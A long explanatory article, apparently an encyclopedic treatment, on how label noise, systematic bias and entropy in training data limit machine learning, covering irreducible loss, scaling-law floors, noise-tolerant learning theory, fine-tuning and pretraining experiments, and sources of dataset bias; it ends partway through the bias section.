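# Bias, noise and entropy in training data as obstacles to reliable machine learning

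## What are bias, noise and entropy in training data?

Training data is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning system learns, such as labeled photographs, graded essays or billions of pages of web text. Noise in such data is error that varies at random around the truth, and it tends to average out as examples accumulate. Bias is error in a consistent direction, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove it. Entropy, a measure that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, gives the unpredictability of an outcome in bits, and a dataset can have high entropy without containing any errors.

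### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple classifier may have a few dozen, and a large language model many billions. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer that the model should learn to reproduce. The label for a photograph might be "husky". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the labels come from the text itself.

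Training proceeds in small steps. Given an input, the model assigns a probability to every possible label. A formula called the loss compares those probabilities with the actual label and returns one number, which is low if the model gave that label a high probability. The loss is usually the logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. A model that gave the label a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit on that example, and a model that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to the next batch of examples.

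This procedure computes the loss from the prediction and the label without checking whether the label is correct, so it adjusts the parameters to fit wrong labels in the same way as correct ones.

Language models are trained in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, which are scored using human judgements or an automatic grader, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of November 2026, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's latent capabilities and the later stages as ways of eliciting them, though it acknowledges that newer methods can make this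 distinction less clear. Faulty data can enter at any stage, whether as a false sentence on a web page, a careless rating or a correct answer that the grader marks wrong.

### Noise and bias in a set of ratings

Suppose that people rate essays on a numerical scale, and suppose for the sake of argument that each essay has a true quality. The simplest description of what they write down is

rating = truth + b + random error

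Here b is the bias, which is the same in every rating. The random error varies between ratings and averages zero. Its standard deviation, or typical size, measures how scattered the ratings are.

If b = 0.5 and the random errors have a spread of 2, a single rating is off by about two points, which hides the half-point bias. Averaging 400 ratings of the same essay makes the positive and negative errors partly cancel. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, to 2/√400 = 0.1, but the bias stays at 0.5.

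| Ratings averaged | Random part | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Collecting more data helps a lot up to about 16 ratings, but the benefit then shrinks quickly. Increasing the number of ratings a hundredfold, from 400 to 40,000, reduces the typical error by only about 0.01.

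The ratings alone don't reveal the bias b. Anyone can estimate the random spread from how much the raters disagree, but a constant bias shifts every rating equally and leaves the disagreement unchanged. Detecting it requires some outside knowledge of the truth, such as an expert's verdict or a later outcome. Close agreement among raters is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since they may all be biased in the same direction.

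The square-root rule also assumes that the raters err independently. If the errors of each pair of raters have a correlation of just 0.05, perhaps because the raters learned from the same manual, the random error in the 400-rating average is 0.46 instead of 0.1. More ratings would not bring it below about 0.45, because averaging doesn't remove errors that raters share, just as it doesn't remove bias.

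Bias here is a statistical term. Prejudice against a social group is one source of it, but so is a miscalibrated thermometer.

### Uniform, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Many labels are categories, so their errors have no numerical size. Researchers describe these errors by listing how often each true class is given each label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets out the usual taxonomy.

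Under uniform (or "symmetric") noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the others. With ten classes and an error rate of 20%, an example keeps its correct label 80% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong ones about 2.2% of the time. Under class-dependent noise, these probabilities vary with the true class; for example, huskies are mislabeled as wolves far more often than as teapots. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of error depends on the particular example. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) justifies this by noting that people mislabel blurred images more often than sharp ones. Its formula also includes the rater, because experts make fewer mistakes.

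Real label errors mostly seem to be instance-dependent. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test of whether errors depend only on the true class, and concluded that in real-world data they very probably do not. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) also treats instance-dependent noise as the better model of annotators' mistakes. Much of the theory still rests on the two simpler kinds of noise. Both assume, as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out, that all members of a class share the same risk of a wrong label. The 2020 survey found that most existing algorithms assumed noise unrelated to the individual example, because the alternative is hard to model.

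That assumption matters because there is no sharp line between instance-dependent noise and bias. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 husky photographs, 500 were taken in snow. Labellers call a husky in snow a wolf 70% of the time and make no other mistakes, so 350 labels are wrong, an error rate of 3.5%. If the same 350 errors were spread evenly across the photographs, every kind of husky photograph would still be labelled correctly about 96.5% of the time, and a model that learned those frequencies would predict "husky" for all of them.

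But the model can use the snow as a cue. Among snowy huskies the most frequent label is "wolf", and the loss is lowest if the model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.7. Ten times as many photographs would include 5,000 snowy huskies, still 70% of them mislabelled, and would reinforce the mistake. (If the labellers had mislabelled only 30% of the snowy pictures, "husky" would have remained the top answer, but with too low a probability.) Each error may well have been due to chance, but together the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn like any other.

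The same thing happens with numerical ratings when b varies from essay to essay. If graders add half a point to long essays and subtract half a point from short ones, their average bias is zero over a pile split evenly between the two. But a model that can observe length will still learn to rate long essays a full point higher than short ones of equal quality. The difference between noise and bias therefore depends partly on what the model can observe. A grader's bad mood leaves no trace in the essay, so its effects average out over many graders and days, but a model can learn an error that is tied to something in the input.

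### Entropy and the best achievable loss

Noise and bias are both departures from a truth. Entropy needs no truth, only probabilities. If an outcome x has probability p(x), its surprisal is log₂(1/p(x)) bits, and the entropy is the average surprisal:

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and a flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard interpretation that entropy is a lower bound on the average length of the code needed to communicate the outcomes.

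Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X. For example, the next letter of an English text is hard to guess without seeing the letters before it, but after a "q" it is nearly certain to be "u".

A model does not have the true probabilities p; it has estimates, q. Its average loss is the cross-entropy, Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)), and this splits exactly into two parts:

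cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only if the two match. Training can reduce the divergence but not the entropy, which is a property of the data. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the identity to language models and shows that the irreducible loss, H(Y|X), is exactly the loss of the best possible predictor.

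An example shows how noise raises it. Take a set of yes/no questions whose answers follow with certainty from the input. With clean labels a perfect model has a loss of 0. Now flip 10% of the labels at random. The best achievable loss becomes

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

and the model that achieves it gives the true answer a probability of 0.9. A more confident model, with 0.99 on the true answer, has an average loss of 0.677 bits, of which 0.208 is KL divergence. A model with complete confidence in the truth has an infinite loss as soon as it meets a flipped label. So the best-scoring model is one that has built the labellers' error rate into its own confidence.

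Flipping all the labels instead of a tenth of them brings the loss floor back to 0, because a label that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. A model trained on such data would reach a loss of 0 and answer every question wrong. Unlike random errors, a fully consistent error doesn't raise the loss. For example, if every web page repeats the same false date, learning it helps a model predict text as much as a true date would.

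Entropy is not in itself an error either. If the task is instead to forecast whether a patient will recover, and 90% of patients with the same test results do, every label is correct but the lowest achievable average loss is again 0.469 bits. This dataset and the one with flipped labels cannot be told apart by their loss alone, although a model should answer the yes/no questions with a confident "yes" and give the patient a 90% chance of recovery.

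Natural text is full of this legitimate unpredictability. The phrase "She opened the door and saw" has thousands of reasonable continuations, and none of them is a mistake. The same corpus also contains mistakes, such as typing errors and wrong dates, which raise the loss in the same way. Other material is unpredictable but reflects neither a writer's choice nor a mistake. Finzi and colleagues cite configuration files with randomly generated keys, which have high entropy but contain almost nothing to learn.

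Some apparent randomness depends on the predictor. A good pseudorandom number generator's output is fully determined by its secret seed, yet it looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power and doesn't know the seed. Finzi and colleagues use such cases to argue that a useful account of information must include the observer's computing limits. Missing context has a similar effect. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* divides the floor for a task into a resolvable part and a subjective part. Richer context can help with the resolvable part, but neither a bigger model nor more context removes the subjective part, for which the paper recommends redefining the task.

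### How low the floor is for natural language

Shannon made the first estimate of the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a passage. He arrived at about 1 bit per character, compared with 4.8 bits if all 27 symbols (the letters and the space) were equally likely. Language models can now do the guessing. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured 2.56 nats per token. A nat is 1.44 bits, so at three to four characters per token this is close to Shannon's figure. They found lower entropy in children's stories and higher entropy in poetry, which suggests that English has no single entropy value.

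The entropy of a given kind of text is also not a single number, because it depends on how much context the predictor has. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models on web text. A model's loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy, so each measurement is an upper bound. Shannon thought the entropy stopped falling at around 100 characters of context, but their estimates were still falling at 10,000. Poems seemed to level off at a higher value, though Scheibner and colleagues could not say whether this reflects poetry itself or how much of it the models had seen in training. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that different classes of model converge on the same curve as their training data grows, which is good evidence that the decline is a property of the text. It is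 unknown where the decline ends, and *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that estimates of this kind converge extremely slowly.

Developers usually meet the floor in another form, as a term in a scaling law. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted

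L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as models grow and the third as data grows. E is what would be left with infinite quantities of both. Hoffmann and colleagues identified it with the "entropy of natural text" and put it at 1.69 nats per token. For Chinchilla, their own model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.92. On that reading nearly nine-tenths of the loss was beyond the reach of any improvement.

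The value now appears too low. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, refitted the formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new value is only 0.13 higher, but the refit cuts the estimated reducible part of Chinchilla's loss by almost a third, from about 0.23 nats to 0.16.

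Better fitting does not fully solve the problem, because a low floor that the loss approaches slowly and a higher floor that it approaches quickly can look almost identical over the range where data exist. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) introduces a search method that finds all the near-best fits instead of just one. On synthetic data, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the optimum gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 75 at 300 times the scale of the training runs. On four published sets of real runs, estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146.

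The choice of formula affects the estimated floor even more than the choice of fit. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on program code. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.219. A more flexible formula, the Farseer law, gave 0.0000008 on the same runs, and it also came closer to the measured loss of three further models, each trained with more computing power than any of the 117. Luo and colleagues defend a floor near zero on the grounds that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a finite corpus, so its continuation within the corpus is unique. This is correct, but it applies to memorising a fixed collection. Even if only one token followed a passage in the corpus, others might have, and those alternatives still contribute to the loss on new code.

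The fitted irreducible loss, E, also depends on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher irreducible loss for diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in several steps, than for models that generate one token at a time. The entropy of text cannot depend on the model, so a fitted E must partly reflect the model and the fitting method as well as the unpredictability of the data. It is safer to treat E as a parameter of a curve than as a measurement of language.

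Recent models are approaching the estimates of the entropy of text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte with 512 bytes of context. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, had reached 0.638. OpenAI tracks its progress by the loss on its internal codebase, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for the model that began to produce its major results in mathematics. The company does not expect to reach zero and says it does not know the inherent entropy of the data. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the 0.76 further training could remove, or how much of the rest comes from mistakes in the code rather than from programmers' freedom to write the same thing in different ways.

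## How much random error can a learner tolerate?

If people get yes/no labels wrong at random, a learner with enough data can still find the right rule at any error rate below one half. The amount of data needed rises steeply as the rate approaches one half. The guarantee requires the errors to be unrelated to the individual example, and it can fail when they cluster on examples the learner can recognise.

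### Labels flipped at random

The classical result comes from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). Its running example is a customs official who searches every traveller's luggage to learn a yes-or-no rule for spotting smugglers. The official sometimes overlooks a stash or wrongly accuses an innocent traveller. Suppose this happens with the same probability η for every traveller, and that the official is choosing among N candidate rules, one of which is correct.

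The correct rule disagrees with the official's records only where the records are wrong, which is a fraction η of the time. A rule that misjudges a fraction d of travellers disagrees with the records in two situations: when the rule is wrong and the record right, and when the rule is right and the record wrong. Together these give

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

Noise therefore adds the same η to every rule's apparent error and shrinks the differences between rules by a factor of 1 − 2η, but it doesn't change their order. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives this as the reason why simply choosing the best-fitting rule still works. With η = 0.2, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers disagrees with 26% of the records, against 20% for the correct rule, so the official has to detect a gap of six percentage points instead of ten.

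By the square-root rule of the previous section, a gap half as wide takes four times as much data to detect. Angluin and Laird's argument leads to a sufficient sample size of

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with a worse rule. Say the official wants to be 98% sure of a rule that is right for at least 80% of travellers, and has 1,000 candidates. The formula gives 576 searches if the records are accurate, about 1,600 if 20% are wrong and about 14,400 if 40% are. (With records known to be perfect, the official could just discard every rule that contradicts one, and 55 searches would do.)

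| Share of labels flipped, η | Remaining signal, 1 − 2η | Data needed, as a multiple of η = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2,500 |

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower bound on the number of examples needed that contains the same factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², so no better method can avoid it. The bound holds even for learners that can use quantum versions of the examples.

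At η = 1/2 the multiple becomes infinite. Each label is then a coin flip unrelated to the truth, so every rule disagrees with half the records. Above 1/2 the labels become informative again, provided the learner knows to reverse them. Labels that are wrong 60% of the time are then as useful as labels that are wrong 40% of the time.

A learner can tolerate more random error when there are more classes. Peng and Jin (2025) show in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* that if errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, labels become useless at an error rate of (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of classes. For ten classes, that is 90%. Below that rate, the true label is still more common than any single wrong one.

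### Correcting the loss for known error rates

The right rule can be hard to find even when the data contain enough information to identify it. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for a very simple family of rules, which means that no efficient general method is known. Practical training instead minimises a smoother loss, such as the logarithmic loss of the previous section. Noise does distort this loss, and the labellers' error rate becomes part of the model's confidence.

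Unequal error rates also change which answer the model gives. If annotators miss 40% of true positives but never mark a negative as positive, the model that best fits their labels predicts "positive" only when the true probability of a positive is above 83%. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) introduced a corrected loss that removes both distortions on average.

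Write ℓ(t, +) for the ordinary loss of a prediction t when the label is positive, and ℓ(t, −) for its loss when the label is negative. Let ρ₊ be the chance that a true positive carries a negative label, and ρ₋ the chance of the opposite mistake. The aim is a new loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. A true positive keeps its label with probability 1 − ρ₊, and a true negative with probability 1 − ρ₋, so ℓ̃ has to satisfy two equations:

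(1 − ρ₊) ℓ̃(t, +) + ρ₊ ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, +)

ρ₋ ℓ̃(t, +) + (1 − ρ₋) ℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, −)

Multiplying the first by (1 − ρ₋) and the second by ρ₊, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ̃(t, −). The factor left in front of ℓ̃(t, +) is (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which simplifies to 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Dividing by it gives

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

and the same steps with the signs exchanged give

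ℓ̃(t, −) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(t, −) − ρ₋ ℓ(t, +)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, its ordinary loss is 0.15 bits when the label is positive and 3.32 bits when it is negative. With both error rates at 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.90 and 4.38. For a true positive, 80% of labels are correct and 20% are wrong, so the corrected loss averages 0.8 × (−0.90) + 0.2 × 4.38. Up to rounding, this is 0.15, the average loss the model would have had on clean labels.

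*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can fall below zero, as it does here, even when the original never does. The correction also widens the gap between the two loss values by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so each example counts for more and the average takes more examples to settle. With equal error rates, the divisor is the familiar 1 − 2η. The correction removes the systematic distortion, but the learner still needs the extra data.

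It must also know ρ₊ and ρ₋ in advance, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck of such methods in practice. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the rates were known. In their experiments, they tried several values and kept the ones that gave the best accuracy on held-out noisy data, and moderately wrong rates usually did little harm. Angluin and Laird had shown that a learner can estimate a uniform error rate η from the data, because the lowest rate at which any candidate rule disagrees with the noisy labels approaches η. That works if one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Otherwise, the estimate also includes the rules' own errors or real unpredictability in the outcome.

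On an artificial dataset that a straight line could separate, the corrected loss reached 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels in each class flipped. Results were much worse on small real datasets. On a dataset of 270 heart patients, accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels flipped but 57% with 40% flipped, barely better than always guessing the more common class. By the square rule, 270 labels with that much noise are about as useful as 11 clean ones.

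### Memorisation and early learning in deep networks

Angluin and Laird's theory covers a learner with a limited list of rules, but a deep network can represent so many rules that one of them will fit almost any set of labels, including the wrong ones. Three papers from 2017 examined what this means in practice, and their findings seemed at first to support different conclusions.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. The labels then had no relation to the images, yet the networks reached a training accuracy of 100%. On new images they scored about 10%, which is chance. The networks also memorised the labels when random pixels replaced the photographs. Low training error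 was therefore no evidence that a network had learned anything general.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit and colleagues tracked networks as they trained on image sets with some random labels. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted the wrong labels, then fell as they memorised them. The networks tended to learn patterns shared by many examples before learning the exceptions one by one.

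Rolnick and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples for every clean one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Test accuracy stayed above 90% because the correct digit was still the most common label. With ten digits, about 10 of the 100 random labels are right by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 labels in 101 and each wrong digit gets about 10. This lead of one percentage point is small, but it is the same for every digit, and tens of thousands of examples are enough to reveal it.

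These findings are compatible because correct labels reinforce one another and random ones don't. Peng and Jin measured this through gradients, the parameter adjustments computed from each training example. The gradients of any two clean examples had an average similarity of 0.52, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. For corrupted examples the average was 0.001. When a training step averages over a batch of examples, the clean adjustments add up and the corrupted ones largely cancel. Doubling the batch from four to eight examples, with half of them corrupted, raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 3.0 to 3.8.

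A network thus learns the shared pattern quickly. It memorises the mistakes later, if training goes on long enough and there are few enough examples for it to fit each one. Early stopping uses this delay by ending training when accuracy on a held-out validation set stops improving. With uniform noise, this works even if the validation labels are noisy too, because the better model still scores higher. Under Angluin and Laird's formula, models with true accuracies of 90% and 95% would score 74% and 77% on yes/no labels with 20% flipped.

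### Where tolerance ends

Angluin and Laird also gave an example in which a wrong rule fits the labels better than the correct one. There are two kinds of item, a and b, and the correct label for both is "yes". Item a makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time. Item b makes up the other 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, which is the overall error rate and just under one half. A rule that labels a "no" and b "yes" disagrees with only 47.2%, so more data would make the learner more likely to choose the wrong rule.

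Learning the correct rule depends on the error rate for each recognisable kind of example, which here exceeds one half for item a. If the rate is below one half for every kind, the correct rule still has the fewest expected disagreements with the labels, even when some examples are much noisier than others. Diochnos considers an opponent who gets a chance to corrupt each label with probability η, below one half, and may choose whether to use it. Learning then needs no more data than with purely random flips, because the opponent cannot make any kind of example wrong more often than right.

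A learner can tolerate much less noise if the opponent can replace the whole example along with its label. Suppose that two rules differ only on one rare item, which makes up a fraction ε of honest data. The opponent can replace a fraction η of the examples, and always submits that item with the wrong label. The honest label then appears at a rate of ε(1 − η) and the false one at a rate of η. These rates are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), and at or above this level of tampering the learner cannot determine which rule is true, however much data it has. To guarantee an error below 1%, a learner has to keep such tampering under about 0.99% of the examples, compared with up to 50% for random label flips.

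Annotators can cause the same kind of failure without malice. In the previous section's example, they marked 70% of the huskies photographed in snow as wolves. Early stopping offers little protection here, because many photographs share the mistake and a network may well learn it early. If the same annotators also labelled the validation set, a model that has learned their mistake would match 70% of the labels on huskies in snow, while a model that classifies all of these huskies correctly would match only 30%. The validation score would therefore rise as the model learned the mistake, and the developer would keep the faulty model. The developer would need labels from a better source to detect the problem.

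Experiments support this. Peng and Jin report that systematic mislabelling caused a catastrophic drop in a classifier's accuracy, while random errors did not. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, cite similar evidence for language from Zhu and colleagues (2022). They found that BERT, an early pretrained language model, withstood synthetic label noise but did substantially worse with realistic, instance-dependent errors. Robustness to random flips is therefore a poor guide to how a model will cope with human mistakes.

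### Wrong answers and typing errors in fine-tuning

Li and Sen's own experiments compare errors in the answers with errors in the input text. They fine-tuned three language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama-2 with 7 billion, on three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on clean data. For label noise, they replaced the correct output with a wrong one. In the other two treatments, they kept the correct output and added either typing errors to about 10% of the input words or grammatical errors, such as "the food were terrible", to about 15%.

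Accuracy on the review task, in percent, with 40% of the examples corrupted:

| Model | Clean data | Flipped labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

Typing and grammatical errors made almost no difference, and on some tasks scores rose slightly. A negative review with a misspelt word is still negative, so its label remains correct, and training on such errors may even help the model handle untidy input. Flipped labels, by contrast, weaken the relation between text and label that the model is meant to learn.

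GPT-2's 75.5% accuracy with flipped labels came from flips that Li and Sen had selected for their influence on training. With randomly chosen flips, it scored 82.3%. Results at 40% noise also vary so much that one run is a poor guide to the next. When Li and Sen repeated the Llama-2 run at that level with three other random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. One run suffered no damage, while another did far worse than random guessing. The square rule suggests why both are possible. At 40% noise, the 10,000 training reviews are worth about 400 clean ones. That may be plenty for a model that can already interpret reviews, but the signal in any one training step is weak enough for chance to determine the step's direction.

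Wrong outputs did less harm in translation, at least for the larger models. Llama-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 52.0 to 50.4. One plausible reason is that the wrong translations were unrelated sentences drawn from a large pool, so no particular error competed with the right answer, whereas every flipped review label supports the same wrong one. But question answering doesn't fit this explanation well, because its wrong answers also came from a large pool and Qwen2's score still dropped from 68.0 to 49.7.

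### Comparing language models, classifiers and image generators

Peng and Jin trained several kinds of model from scratch with up to one corrupted example for every clean one, an error rate of 50%. They lengthened training in proportion, so each model saw as much clean data as it would have without the noise. This isolates the effect of the errors, but it understates the harm when the training budget is fixed, because corrupted examples would then replace clean ones.

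GPT-2's loss on clean test text rose by 0.72 nats per token, from 2.87 to 3.59. Peng and Jin call the increase modest, although it means that the model was on average about half as confident in the correct next token. But if half the training targets are random, the best-fitting model gives about half its probability to random tokens, which raises its loss on clean text by up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Nearly all of the measured increase is therefore consistent with a model that learned the language about as well as before and also learned the error rate.

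At the highest noise level, training failed to converge with the normal batch size, so Peng and Jin had to make the batches twelve times larger to reach that result.

For image classifiers, the effect of label noise depended heavily on the size of the dataset. At 50% noise, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 85.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.5% to 45.9% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 74.8%, which Peng and Jin attribute to the extra training. The lack of visible harm agrees with the theory, because the errors were spread over 999 wrong classes and there was plenty of data to average over.

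Image generators did far worse. Peng and Jin trained diffusion models to draw a picture of a requested class and had a separate classifier check the result. On CIFAR-10, the share of pictures that matched the request dropped from 94% to 41%, while image quality hardly changed. Peng and Jin explain the contrast by the amount of information in the input. A long text or a photograph narrows down the answer, but a one-word label gives very little information about what a picture should look like. In support, they found that training on flawed outputs raised the loss of a summarisation model, which takes long articles as input, by 17.9%, compared with 31.5% for a translation model, which takes short sentences. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so the comparison is at most suggestive.

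Another, simpler explanation is that the generator reproduces its training data faithfully. If half the labels are wrong, half the training pictures labelled "cat" show something else, so the generator will draw something else half the time when asked for a cat. Multiplying the clean score of 94% by the share of correct labels gives a predicted score of 47% at this noise level and 86% at the lowest one, where Peng and Jin measured 84%. The classifier avoids this problem because it gives only its top answer, which is still correct. Random errors average out when a system picks the most probable answer, but they reappear when it samples from everything it has learned.

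### Random text and diverging loss in pretraining

Noise can also stop a model from learning at all. In large pretraining runs, the loss sometimes climbs and never recovers. Engineers call this divergence and have often blamed it on bad data. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They inserted random tokens into clean text, as a stand-in for material such as hash codes, and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They ran every configuration with 20 random seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps.

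None of the runs on clean data diverged. For a model with 540 million parameters, no run diverged when 30% of the tokens were random, but all 20 did at 70%. Deeper models diverged more easily, while width had little effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

The type of noise also mattered. Tokens drawn from a set of just five caused far more divergence than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, whether the five were common or rare. The five-token noise has much lower entropy, 2.3 bits per token against 17.6, so the danger that noise poses to training evidently can't be judged by its entropy. This may also explain a disagreement with Ru and colleagues, who drew their noise from the full vocabulary and reported in 2025 that it had little effect on pretraining and caused no divergence.

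Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Attention uses scores for how strongly each token should draw on the others. If these scores grow too large, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training becomes unstable. Training was liable to diverge when the largest score passed about 1,800 early on. Learning rates that are too high cause a similar failure, but at scores above about 4,000, so an engineer can use the scores to tell the two causes apart.

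A known architectural change, QK-layernorm, limits the scores by rescaling the quantities that produce them. It prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise. The risk of divergence therefore depends on the model's design as much as on the data, and the failure rates apply to models without this safeguard. Even among the runs without QK-layernorm that stayed stable, those with more noise ended with a higher loss on clean text. Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data first wherever possible.

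## How does bias in the data become bias in the model?

A dataset becomes biased when its makers collect too few examples from some groups, record some groups less accurately than others, or use a convenient label in place of the quantity they want. Even complete and accurate data preserves the results of past decisions. A model learns these patterns like any others, and under some conditions its predictions are more skewed than the data.

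### Sampling, measurement and history

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but the model does not improve. The smile detector had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model had learned from human ratings, and the new ratings contained the same prejudice as the old ones.

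The smile detector suffered from representation bias, and so does ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, and classifiers trained on it recognise a "bridegroom" less reliably in pictures from India or Pakistan. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because a group that makes up 5% of the population makes up about 5% of a random sample, which may be too few examples to learn from. Collecting more data from that group helps.

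The hiring model suffered from measurement bias, in which the recorded quantity differs from the intended one in a way that depends on the group. Police data is a common example, because it records arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 10% of the residents of each of two districts commit an offence in a given year, and the police catch 20% of offenders in one district and 40% in the other. The arrest rates are then 2% and 4%, and a model trained on arrests will rate the second district as twice as risky. Collecting ten times as many records would only make the estimate of this false ratio more precise. If the police respond by sending more patrols to the second district, the gap in the records will widen.

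Suresh and Guttag expect purely random measurement errors to average out, which is true of errors in a numerical label but not of errors in the inputs. If random error accounts for half the variation in a recorded input, a straight-line fit gives only half the true slope, however large the dataset.

Historical bias can remain even when sampling and measurement are perfect. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so about one in twenty photographs in an accurate collection of their chief executives would show a woman. People disagree about whether a model that reproduces this figure is biased, and we discuss that dispute at the end of this section.

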